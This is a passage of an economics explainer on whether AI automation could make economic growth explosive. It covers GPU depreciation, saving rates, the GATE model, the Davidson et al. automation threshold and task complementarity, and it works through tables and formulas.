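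Newer chips seem to fail much less often. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) uses records from the Delta cluster at the American supercomputing centre NCSA. Operators there replaced four of 448 Nvidia A100s over 895 days, or 0.36% a year, and two of 608 H100s over 146 days, or 0.82% a year, although the H100 figure rests on only those two cards. A widely repeated failure rate of 9% a year comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model, but Zeoli points out that Meta counted interruptions to the training job, not replaced cards. Operators can fix most GPU memory errors, for example, by remapping the faulty memory and restarting.

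Cloud companies eventually switch off chips that still work. According to Zeoli, Google retired its last P100s in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch. Microsoft retired the V100 after eight years, and both companies retired the older K80 after about seven. These periods are counted from each chip's launch, so chips bought later served for less time.

The fiercest dispute is over the useful life that companies assume for a chip when they spread its cost across their accounts. The investor Michael Burry says the largest technology companies assume lives that are too long. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports his estimate that they will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Burry puts the economic life of a chip at two to three years, while Nvidia says its customers use four to six, according to the National Law Review. In 2025,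 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers, while Meta lengthened its estimate.

Fortune (2026) reports an argument supporting Burry, that a chip is obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its running costs, the cost of capital and its share of the purchase price. By that test, a chip's life is much shorter than the five or six years assumed in the accounts. But Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the official estimates are unreasonable, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal replies that the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the accounts are right or that the investment pays off.

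| What ends the chip's life | Life in years | Equivalent loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Economic obsolescence, according to Burry | 2–3 | 33–50% |
| Failure on Titan, as used in *GATE* | About 3 | 30% |
| End of useful life in company accounts | 4–6 | 17–25% |
| Retirement by cloud companies | 7–9 | 11–14% |
| Physical replacement at Delta | Not known | Under 1% |

The fourth row is probably the closest to what a growth model needs. The hardware stock measures computing capacity, and a three-year-old chip still does as many calculations as when it was new. It has lost market value mainly because new chips do more for the same money, and that improvement is already included in the models as a rise in hardware quality, $H$. Subtracting the lost value as well would count the same progress twice. However, if electricity or data-centre space runs short, companies may scrap working chips to make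 room for better ones, and obsolescence then does reduce capacity. Assuming 20% depreciation therefore looks reasonable or slightly high, and 30% looks high for current chips.

The depreciation rate makes little difference while the stock of AI computing is growing as fast as it is now. If the stock doubles every seven months with depreciation of 20% a year, it grows about 3.3-fold a year. With the same purchases, depreciation of 10% would raise this to 3.6-fold, and 30% would lower it to 3.0-fold. The rate would matter far more in an economy near the threshold, where investment and depreciation are almost equal.

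### Would people still save?

Growth models often assume a constant saving rate because it keeps people's choices out of the equations. The rate then affects when a singularity happens, but not whether it does. The assumption could mislead only if saving collapsed as growth accelerated. That could happen, because people who expect to be ten times richer in a few years have less reason to save today.

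Trammell and Korinek show that higher returns outweigh this effect under standard assumptions. In a fully automated economy without depreciation, an investor earns a return of $A$, the output of a unit of capital. If people plan their spending to get the most satisfaction from it over time, consumption grows at the rate

$$\frac{A - \theta}{\nu}$$

Here $\theta$ measures impatience, and $\nu$ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If $A$ keeps rising, so does the growth rate of consumption. Consumption cannot keep accelerating unless output does too, so people must be saving enough to sustain both.

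Suppose the return starts at 10% and rises by 2% of itself each year, with $\theta$ = 2% and $\nu$ = 2. Consumption growth then rises from 4% to about 19% a year over 70 years. In the long run, capital and consumption grow at nearly the same rate, so we can set capital growth, $sA$, equal to the expression above. The saving rate then approaches $1/\nu$, which is half of output in this example.

The argument fails if $\nu$ rises without limit, and quickly enough, as people get richer. People would then care so little about further consumption that they would not wait for it, even for enormous returns. There is no direct evidence about people that rich. Trammell and Korinek also note that automation moves income between groups with different saving habits. Wage earners currently save less than people who live on capital income, so a shift towards capital could raise saving. In other models,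 most capital belongs to retired people who want to spend soon, so the same shift could lower saving. Either effect changes the level of saving, but a lasting collapse would require much more than a one-time transfer of income.

### Adjustment costs

People who want to invest more cannot always turn the money into machines quickly. New chip factories take around two years to build, and firms that rush pay more for equipment, materials and skilled workers. Economists represent this with an adjustment cost, an extra charge that rises with the speed of expansion.

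In *GATE*, the charge depends on how much new computing firms add each year as a fraction of the existing stock, including replacements for chips they lose. The default settings imply the following costs:

| New capacity as a share of the stock | Total cost, relative to the normal price |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 10 times |

These costs look too steep for present conditions. If the stock of computing doubles every seven months and 30% of it wears out each year, the same formula gives a cost of about 21 times the normal price. The stock has grown at about this pace, yet computing has become cheaper. Costs might rise more steeply once AI uses most of the world's chip-making capacity.

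Such costs, though steep, do not change the condition for blow-up. When expansion is fast, the growth rate in this formula rises only with the fourth root of spending relative to the stock. This divides both $\sigma$ and $1-\alpha$ by four, so the first factor of the loop gain, $\sigma/(1-\alpha)$, stays the same. The costs do weaken the acceleration. In the illustration with $\gamma = 2$, the $\varepsilon$ of the one-variable equation for technology falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so growth speeds up much more gradually. A fixed maximum on how fast factories can expand would be a more serious obstacle, because then no amount of spending could make the hardware stock grow faster than exponentially.

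### GATE: investment that responds to expected returns

*GATE*, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, drops the constant saving rate. An imaginary planner, who wants to maximise people's satisfaction from consumption over time, divides each year's output among consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. The planner also divides computing between training AI models and running them.

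The rest of the model has three parts. The first converts spending into effective compute, the product of computing capacity and software efficiency. The second converts effective compute into automation, which begins once the largest training run passes a threshold. Each further tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks until AI can do them all. In the third, AI, human workers and ordinary capital produce output. Tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so those that AI cannot yet do limit the gains from automating the others. Higher output pays for more computing, which raises effective compute again.

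GATE contains this feedback but cannot produce a singularity. Software efficiency and hardware quality both have upper limits, and each improves more slowly as it approaches its limit. Technology outside AI stays constant. Once AI can do everything, the economy therefore approaches the steady growth of $Y = AK$. *GATE* explains that letting AI improve other technology would often lead to hyperbolic growth, and that a planner's problem is hard to analyse when future consumption has no bound. The returns to spending on software research are also low, at about 0.44 in the default settings. This figure is derived from an estimate of 1.25 for research labour, on the assumption that research increases less than proportionally with spending. GATE is therefore informative about investment before full automation, but much less so about whether a singularity would follow.

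Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the best level of AI investment for 2025 in their model would have been $25 trillion, almost a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. The planner invests this much, years before most of the benefits arrive, because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, which makes it very valuable to bring forward the date at which AI can do their work. A model with a constant saving rate leaves out this early surge in investment and could therefore underestimate early growth.

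Growth accelerates well before automation is complete. In the default simulation, it exceeds 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks and passes 30% a year when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. Potlogea and Ho don't believe the model's timing, and call its forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

They therefore tested three changes that should slow growth. One makes the planner undervalue research tenfold, as companies may when competitors share the benefits. Another makes the planner assume a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. The last prevents people who lose their work to AI from moving to other tasks. Undervaluing research barely affected initial investment, but adding the uncertainty lowered it from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three changes, growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and exceeded 30% around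 full automation.

Some critics say the model is too optimistic because it leaves out the slow adoption of new technology, the robots that physical tasks need and the market power of AI companies. Others say it is too cautious because it rules out a software-only explosion and progress in other technology. Epoch AI concedes much of this. Its announcement post, *GATE* (2025), calls some of the model's predictions unrealistic and advises against treating any of them as precise. Epoch AI also warns in the documentation that the numerical search for the planner's best choices can fail, so surprising results may be errors.

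The gap between $25 trillion and actual investment is the hardest result to interpret. Potlogea and Ho see it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they admit they cannot fully explain it and that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. The second explanation deserves more weight than they give it. In the default version, the planner knows that enough computing will eventually automate every task. Real investors cannot know this, nor can they count on collecting the wages that AI replaces. The simulation therefore shows how much investment full automation could justify if it were certain, but it is a much weaker guide to how much people will actually save.

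## Labour shares and how much automation crosses the threshold

Labour holds growth back in these models because an economy can use its savings to add machines but not people. The feedback gets stronger as AI takes over more of labour's tasks. Davidson and colleagues derived a single inequality for how much automation is enough to make growth explosive. With their estimates, this happens once AI does about 13% of the tasks in every sector. Two-thirds of the feedback behind that figure comes from chip research, so the result depends heavily on the accuracy of the Moore's Law data.

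### When output still produced people

An input is accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because people invest part of what they produce. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that labour used to be accumulable too. For most of the last 10,000 years, more output meant more food and so more people, who produced more output and had more ideas.

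Capital alone has diminishing returns, but if the workforce doubles along with the capital stock, output doubles too. Any steady improvement in technology then makes growth accelerate.

This loop ended with the demographic transition, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children although they could afford more. Davidson uses the transition to explain why the growth of world output sped up greatly over 10,000 years, yet output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the last 150 years. Trammell and Korinek explain that since the transition, capital has accumulated with output but labour has not, so growth has depended on making each worker more productive. AI labour would restore the loop and make it faster, because buying a chip takes much less time than raising a worker.

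Economies have overcome the limits of a fixed input before. *Explosive growth from substitution* draws on work by the economists Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, who estimated a growth model on centuries of British data. From 1750, Britain's population, wages and capital stock all grew quickly. If production had still needed as much land as before, land would have become scarce and rents would have soared. Instead, rents stayed almost flat, probably because coal and steam power replaced farmland and the organic fuel grown on it. Labour may be harder to replace because it has a far wider range of uses than farmland.

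### Moving labour's exponent to AI

Davidson and colleagues start from a labour share of 0.6, slightly below the two-thirds in the earlier examples. With an automated share $f_Y$, goods production becomes

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}\left(C^{f_Y} L^{1-f_Y}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

where $K$ is ordinary capital, $C$ is AI labour and $L$ is human labour. In this section $\alpha$ is the exponent on ordinary capital alone, 0.4, and does not include the machines that take over labour's tasks.

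If AI does 20% of the tasks, the measured labour share falls from 60% to 48% of output. But $1-\alpha$, the combined exponent on both kinds of labour, is still 0.6. The condition for a singularity uses this initial share, because using 0.48 would count the same automation twice.

Since Cobb–Douglas exponents equal cost shares, $f_Y$ is the share of the original wage bill that paid for the tasks AI now does. It is not a count of tasks in job descriptions, and it excludes tasks that AI could do but doesn't. New kinds of work can also lower it. Trammell and Korinek warn that forecasts based on today's tasks may underestimate how far off full automation is, because people keep finding new and often more complex tasks. If AI did 15% of today's tasks, measured by wages, and new human tasks later accounted for 30% of labour's exponent, AI's share would fall to 10.5%.

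### The condition with four sectors

A permanent 1% rise in AI labour affects the future amount of AI labour through goods production, software research, chip research and all other research.

In goods production, output rises at once by $0.6 f_Y$ percent. Part of the extra output goes into buildings and machines, which raise output again, and in the long run this multiplies the initial effect by $1/(1-\alpha)$, or 1.67. This cancels the 0.6, so output eventually rises by $f_Y$ percent. Firms spend a constant fraction of output on chips, so the hardware stock rises by the same percentage.

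Software research effort rises by $f_S$ percent, which eventually makes software $f_S r_S$ percent better. Chip research effort likewise rises by $f_H$ percent, which eventually makes chips $f_H r_H$ percent better, so the same spending buys that much more capacity.

Research in the rest of the economy raises general technology, $A$, by $f_A r_A$ percent. Better technology raises output, which in turn raises ordinary capital, so the long-run effect on output is $f_A r_A/(1-\alpha)$ percent. General technology helps AI only through the economic channel.

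AI labour is the product of hardware and software, so the four effects add up. A singularity requires the sum to be greater than the original 1%:

$$f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + \frac{f_A r_A}{1-\alpha} > 1$$

The sum crosses one when the largest eigenvalue of the feedback matrix does. Davidson and colleagues interpret this to mean that growth is explosive when each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

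### How much automation is enough

Davidson and colleagues set $r_S$ at 1, $r_H$ at 5 and $r_A$ at 0.32. With $1-\alpha$ at 0.6, one percentage point of automation adds this much to the sum:

| Where AI does the work | Points added to the sum | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Goods production alone | 1 | 100% |
| Software research alone | 1 | 100% |
| Chip research alone | 5 | 20% |
| Other research alone | 0.53 | Not possible |
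| Software and chip research | 6 | 17% |
| All four sectors equally | 7.53 | 13% |

The shares in the last column bring the sum to exactly one, and a singularity needs slightly more. Automating only goods production or only software research cannot raise the sum above one, so neither alone would produce a singularity. Automating the 13% would reduce labour's share of output from 60% to about 52%, so wages would still be the largest part of national income when the economy crossed the threshold.

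Automating a share of chip research counts five times as much as automating the same share of goods production. Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at about ten in their column summarising the paper, but that doesn't follow from these values. The ratio is close to ten (9.4) only when chip research is compared with research outside AI.

For software alone, the threshold is $1/r_S$, and the value of $r_S$ is disputed. The central estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* range from about 1.2, at which AI would have to do 83% of the research tasks, to about 1.8, at which it would have to do 56%. The newest estimate, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), is 1.07, which gives a threshold of 93%. Its 95% interval runs from 0.45, at which even full automation falls well short, to 2.52, at which automating 40% of the tasks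 would be enough.

Below the threshold, automation still raises growth, and the effect is very uneven. Let the human workforce grow by 1% a year in every sector. The equations above then give these long-run growth rates:

| Tasks automated in every sector | Long-run output growth per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 2.1% |
| 8% | 3.5% |
| 12% | 14% |
| 13% | 65% |
| Above 13.3% | No steady rate |

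The first eight percentage points add 2 points of growth, and the next four add more than 10. Davidson and colleagues put the share that doubles growth at 8%, slightly above the 7% these equations imply. With either figure, someone who extrapolated from the early effects would badly underestimate the later ones. However, an economy could take a long time to reach the higher growth rates because its stocks have to adjust first.

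### Which estimates matter

The condition includes four parameters that economists have to estimate, but only one of them moves the 13% by much.

| Change to the baseline | Threshold with equal automation |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
| Initial labour share of 0.5 | 13.1% |
| $r_S$ = 0.5 | 14.2% |
| $r_S$ = 1.8 | 12.0% |
| $r_A$ = 0 | 14.3% |
| $r_A$ = 0.6 | 12.5% |
| $r_H$ = 2.6 | 19.5% |
| $r_H$ = 1 | 28% |
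| $r_H$ = 0 | 39% |

The initial labour share has little effect on how much automation is needed to cross the threshold. When labour is less important in production, replacing it with AI does less, but ordinary capital is more important and amplifies the effect more. These two changes cancel in goods production, leaving only a small effect through other research.

The value of $r_A$ comes from American productivity data, and the evidence for it is weak. Erdil and colleagues fitted the research equation to the same data and got a best estimate of 0.245, close to the 0.32 that Davidson and colleagues use. But they could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about 0.6 that corrects for a fall in average ability as more people became researchers. That fall would not occur with copies of the best AI model.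 None of this changes the threshold by more than a percentage point.

If we count only Intel's spending on chip research, the Moore's Law data imply an $r_H$ of 2.6, which raises the threshold to almost 20%. If physical limits ended progress in chips, $r_H$ would be zero and AI would have to do 39% of all tasks. This is three times the headline figure, though still far from full automation.

### Land and other fixed inputs

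Land, minerals and other natural inputs might limit growth after labour no longer does. Suppose such an input has an exponent of 0.1 in goods production, which lowers the exponent on ordinary capital to 0.3. One percent more AI labour then eventually raises output by $0.86 f_Y$ percent instead of $f_Y$ percent, and the contribution of other research also falls a little. The threshold for equal automation rises only from 13.3% to 13.7%, because the fixed input does not affect the large contribution from chip research.

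A fixed input matters more if AI automates only goods production. Fully automating production then brings the sum to 0.86, so the economy no longer reaches the boundary. Automating another 3% of chip research would be enough to reach it.

A 10% share of output for natural resources is probably too high. Trammell and Korinek put it below 5% and see no clear rise. They also note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth. With a land share of 5% and other technology improving by 1% a year, full automation of production would raise steady growth from 1.5% to 20% a year. That would be hard to distinguish from a singularity for a long time, though economists would not call it one. A natural input that production needs in nearly fixed proportions would be a more serious limit, because its share of output would rise as it became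 scarce.

### Research needs more than labour

The condition assumes that research uses only labour, human or artificial, which describes AI laboratories poorly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models, and computing accounts for most of the rest.

For example, labour might have an exponent of one third in software research and experimental computing two-thirds, with experimental computing growing in proportion to the hardware stock and the other sectors unchanged. Each percentage point of automated software research would then add a third of a point to the sum directly. But anything that increases the stock of chips would also speed up software research, because researchers could run more experiments.

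| Automated tasks | Research uses only labour | Software research also needs computing |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 100% | Not possible |
| Software and chip research | 17% | 12% |
| All four sectors equally | 13% | 9% |

Adding computing therefore makes a singularity harder to reach through software alone and easier to reach through broad automation. Davidson and colleagues emphasise a case in which AI does all the software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere. Including computing in research lowers the sum for this case from 1.33 to 0.88, which is below the threshold. Raising automation elsewhere from 5% to just over 6% would bring it back to one. The case is therefore close to the threshold under ordinary assumptions about how laboratories work, but the model is too sensitive for the difference between 5% and 6% to be treated as a forecast.

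### Whose labour share?

$f_Y$ covers all goods production, but the feedback depends on how much human labour goes into making chips, power plants and data centres. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can make more machines without people, while consumer goods still need human labour. Capital then grows at a constant rate or faster, even though workers in the consumer sector keep their usual share of that sector's income. If capital has an exponent of 0.4 in the production of consumer goods, machine growth of 15% a year would raise their output by 6% a year.

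In such an economy, the overall labour share could be high even if the loop were strong. Haircuts and teaching could remain human work without slowing the growth of AI labour, as long as they were not used to produce it. The labour share of the AI supply chain, from chip design to construction and electricity, matters more. *Explosive growth from substitution* reports no known serious attempt to measure this share, and suggests dividing the work among researchers, each studying one part of the chain. The post also observes that the labour share of the whole economy had not fallen much so far in the 2020s, which is evidence against large-scale automation of ordinary work but not much evidence about automation in chip factories.

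Cunningham and colleagues point out that output in these models can also stand for the revenue of a single AI company. Better AI models bring in more revenue, which the company spends on more chips, even if GDP hardly changes. This smaller loop already exists, and it can be stronger than the economy-wide loop in the condition because an AI company's revenue can grow much faster than the economy. It cannot stay stronger forever, because the company's customers pay out of their own incomes. Once AI spending is a large part of output, it can grow only about as fast as output, and $f_Y$ becomes the relevant measure again.

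### Six years to a singularity?

Crossing the threshold does not determine when a singularity would occur. To estimate the timing, Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation with starting growth set to match trends in AI progress. They cite recent trends in which the computing stock grows about 3.3-fold a year and training efficiency about threefold. In the simulation, the share of tasks that AI does then rises suddenly and permanently.

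| Tasks automated | Sum in the condition | Singularity after |
|---|---|---|
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | About 6 years |
| 80% of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.13 | About 16 years |
| 20% in every sector | 1.51 | About 9 years |
| 15% in every sector | 1.13 | About 16 years |

The paper's text swaps the two dates for equal automation. The order shown here matches the figure caption, which must be right because more automation cannot delay the singularity.

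Automating 100% of software research instead of 80% brings the singularity forward by ten years. Near the threshold, a small change in the sum makes a large difference to how fast growth accelerates. The date also depends on which sectors are automated. Automating 20% of every sector puts the economy further above the threshold than automating all of software research and 5% of the rest, but the singularity comes three years later than in that case. This is probably because a software improvement raises AI labour at once, whereas better chips and higher output raise it only after firms have bought more hardware.

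With full software automation, a singularity can occur even if $r_S$ is fairly low. With 5% automation elsewhere, the other sectors contribute 0.33, so any $r_S$ above 0.67 still leads to a singularity. The chess estimate of 0.83 would be enough, although the singularity would take longer than six years. But this margin also depends on chip research, which supplies 0.25 of the 0.33. The evidence for $r_S$ is also limited, because much of it comes from chess programs and other software instead of frontier AI, and Tadepalli's interval includes values on both sides of 0.67.

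The simulation's investment rate of 25% of output is harder to defend. Trammell and Korinek report that in 2024 the United States spent about $0.5 trillion, or less than 2% of GDP, on information-processing equipment of every kind. Spending 25% of GDP on computing would require about 15 times as much, or more than $7 trillion a year. The investment rate affects the date of the singularity but not the threshold.

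Most of the recent 3.3-fold annual growth in computing has come from rising spending, since the price of computing has halved only about every 2.5 years. If firms spent a constant fraction of output on chips, as the condition assumes, the hardware stock would eventually grow only as fast as chip quality and output together. On past trends, that would be about a third a year until the feedback became strong enough to raise it. A simulation that starts from recent growth therefore starts with faster growth than a constant investment rate could have produced.

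Davidson and colleagues also give a slower calibration in an appendix. In these equations, the starting speed only changes the unit of time. If everything in the model happened at half the speed, including investment and depreciation, the six years would become twelve and the sixteen would become thirty-two, but the thresholds would stay the same. The dates are therefore much less reliable than the percentages, which themselves assume that the elasticity of substitution between AI's work and human work is exactly one.

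### What a sudden jump leaves out

In the simulation, AI takes over 15% of every sector's tasks in a single day and never takes over any more. Real automation would be gradual. If AI started from none and took over one more percentage point of every sector's tasks each year, it would reach the threshold in 13 years and the simulation's 15% in 15 years. Faster growth along the way would partly offset this delay. AI would also presumably go on to take over 20% of tasks and more, which would bring the singularity forward.

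A sudden jump would also require the estimates of $r$ to hold for much larger increases in research effort. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Directing even a small part of these researchers at AI research would multiply the effort there by far more than it has ever grown in a year.

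Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, doubts that past returns to research would hold after such a jump. The usual research equation sets no upper limit on how fast a large enough workforce can make progress. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory that adds engineers to become more productive. Its productivity will not double within ten minutes, however many it adds, because the engineers have to find, make and test improvements in several rounds.

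Trammell therefore adds another input, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers everything that helps researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results, such as accurate simulators or software that manages teams of AI agents. Effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. Trammell thinks researchers were usually scarcer in the past, so we could learn little from historical data about the limit set by the technology.

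What happens after automation depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the usual condition still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

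An $r_S$ above one is then still necessary for software to explode on a fixed stock of chips, but no longer sufficient. The same problem could affect chip research, where the condition uses an $r_H$ estimated from a period when research effort grew by about 7% a year.

AI systems that do research may be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies start with everything the original has learned, and they can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than a small group of people who disagree.

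Nobody has measured how these effects balance. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. The group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate each other's work would show where the limit lies today. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly research can raise that limit.

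## When scarce inputs hold back abundant ones

The 13% threshold of Davidson and colleagues depends on Cobb–Douglas production, in which enough AI labour can always make up for a shortage of human labour. Many economists doubt that it can. A hospital whose AI reads a million scans an hour still needs people to lift patients, and once the scans are no longer the bottleneck, reading them faster adds almost nothing. If the elasticity of substitution is below one, AI's effect on output shrinks as AI labour becomes abundant, and an economy can cross the threshold and later fall back below it.

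### How AI's contribution fades

Suppose goods production consists of many equally important tasks. AI does a share $f$ of them and people do the rest. Let $\omega$ be the elasticity of substitution between tasks, $C$ AI labour and $L$ human labour. If each kind of labour spreads evenly over its own tasks, effective labour is

$$N = \left[f^{1/\omega}\, C^{-(1-\omega)/\omega} + (1-f)^{1/\omega}\, L^{-(1-\omega)/\omega}\right]^{-\omega/(1-\omega)}$$

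With $f$ and $\omega$ both at one half and $L$ = 1, this simplifies to $4C/(1+C)$, which can never exceed 4.

| AI labour per human worker | Effective labour | Effect of 1% more AI labour | Effective labour under Cobb–Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.5% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.09% | 6.3 |
| 100 | 3.96 | 0.01% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.001% | 63 |

Under Cobb–Douglas, the effect of 1% more AI labour would stay at 0.5% in every row. The condition for a singularity depends on this effect. If AI did half the tasks in all four sectors, the sum in the condition would start at 3.8, far above one. It would fall to one when AI labour reached 6.5 times the human workforce, and to 0.68 at ten times. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and warn that self-sustaining acceleration may not last, because the elasticities that produce it can change.

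The limit on effective labour is $L/(1-f)^{1/(1-\omega)}$. As multiples of the human workforce, it comes to:

| Share of tasks AI does | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 27 | 100 |
| 99% | 720 | 10,000 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

If people keep even 1% of the tasks in every sector, there is no singularity, as Aghion and colleagues found. But the limits in the lower rows of the table are very large, so there could still be a great deal of growth without a singularity. The table is also based on the assumption that people who lose their tasks to AI move to the tasks that remain.

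Fully automated software research can still produce a blow-up in software if $r_S$ exceeds one, regardless of output. But with 5% automation elsewhere, the other sectors' contribution to the sum fades towards zero instead of remaining at 0.33. The simulation that reached a singularity after six years set $r_S$ to exactly 1, so it needed that contribution.

### How fast automation has to spread

Davidson and colleagues reply that the share of tasks AI does will not stay fixed. The explosion can still happen when tasks are complementary if the share of tasks people do shrinks fast enough relative to the growth of AI labour per worker.

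Let $p$ be the percentage of the remaining human tasks that AI takes over each year, and $g$ the growth rate of AI labour per worker (both as continuous rates). In the equation for $N$, AI keeps its share of the spending on labour if

$$p \ge (1-\omega)\,g$$

The lower the elasticity, the faster automation has to spread. At an elasticity of one, the right-hand side is zero, so a fixed share is enough, as before.

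For example, if AI labour per worker grows tenfold a year and the elasticity is 0.5, the human share of tasks has to fall by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, each year. Recent trends in chips and algorithms imply roughly this tenfold growth if training efficiency carries over fully.

| Year | AI labour per worker | Human share of tasks | Effective labour | Effective labour if the human share stays at 50% |
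|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 16% | 10 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 100 | 5% | 87 | 3.96 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.6% | 820 | 4.0 |

Effective labour now rises almost as fast as AI labour, as it would in a fully automated economy. A singularity needs less than that. When AI labour is abundant, effective labour per worker grows at $p/(1-\omega)$, which is a fraction $p/[(1-\omega)g]$ of the growth in AI labour. As long as that fraction is steady, production behaves like Cobb–Douglas with the fraction in place of $f$. The economy therefore only has to keep it above the Cobb–Douglas threshold, $f^*$:

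$$p > f^*(1-\omega)\,g$$

If $f^*$ is 13% in every sector and AI labour grows tenfold a year, AI would have to take over about 14% of the remaining human tasks each year at an elasticity of 0.5, and 19% at an elasticity of 0.3.

This requirement gets harder to meet as growth accelerates. Close to a singularity, $g$ rises without limit, so $p$ must too, and the last human task must be automated by the date of the singularity. If some tasks always remain human, the inequality must eventually fail. If people always do 5% of tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, effective labour can never exceed 400 times the workforce.

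Scarcity gives firms a reason to automate the scarce tasks, because wages for those tasks rise. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models two related, opposing effects of machines that improve as data accumulate. Better machines make automated work cheaper and shift spending towards the tasks people still do, which economists call the Baumol effect. Machines also take over more tasks. If tasks are complements, the share of tasks that are automated keeps rising, and this outweighs the Baumol effect, so capital's share of income grows. The result supports Davidson and colleagues on the direction of change, but it does not establish that the change would be fast enough for a singularity.

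### What past automation contributed

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to measure that pace. It models American production as a set of complementary tasks, each of which firms assign to machines or people, whichever is cheaper. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, but the tasks themselves are "weak links", meaning that unlimited output of some cannot make up for a shortage of others.

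Their accounting starts from a slightly surprising result. At the moment a firm switches a task from people to machines, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards because the machines keep improving faster than people do. Growth in total factor productivity (the output growth that extra capital and labour do not explain) is therefore

$$\text{baseline growth} + \text{capital share} \times \text{machines' lead in productivity growth}$$

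For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the baseline is about −0.1% a year. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and capital's share of income averaged 35%. Multiplying that gap by capital's share gives roughly 1.3% a year, which accounts for all of the measured growth of 1.2% a year.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while the machines they already had kept improving at the actual rate. At least 87% of the productivity growth would have disappeared. When machines improve only at the same tasks, the tasks they cannot do soon limit growth. In the computer industry, stopping new automation in 1987 would have eliminated only about 20% of productivity growth.

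The calculation needs the share of tasks that machines do, which no statistical agency collects. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one by a given year. By these estimates, the automated share of private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti call this their "heroic measurement". If the true pace were half as fast, the minimum lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. In a disclaimer in an earlier version of the paper, from January, they describe the use of ChatGPT as the weak link in their results.

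Their elasticity of 0.3 has better support. They cite a review in which the average estimate of the elasticity between capital and labour is 0.3, and newer studies that find 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates should overstate the elasticity between tasks, because they also capture firms automating new tasks when wages are high. The share of American business income going to computers also suggests an elasticity below one, since it fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% while computing power rose enormously. If the elasticity were above one, cheaper computing would have raised that share.

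Even so, 1.7% a year is far below the 14% to 19% needed for a singularity if AI labour grows tenfold a year. At the historical pace, automation could keep up only if AI labour grew much more slowly.

### Infinite software, and unlimited thinking

A simple calculation shows how strongly weak links can limit output. Suppose AI made some group of tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a share $s$ of GDP, output is multiplied by

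$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\omega/(1-\omega)}$$

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, an infinite supply of software would make the country about 2% richer (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). With the paper's preferred elasticity of 0.3, the gain would be 0.9%.

The example covers what people now buy as software, such as accounting programs and games. In models of AI growth, better software also adds to the supply of workers, so the example of all cognitive work is more relevant. Jones and Tonetti assume that such work earns half of labour's income, or a third of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.3, the formula gives a gain of 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, cites an article by Jones in that journal that gives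 the same 19% gain for AI that replaces half of all inputs. The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2.

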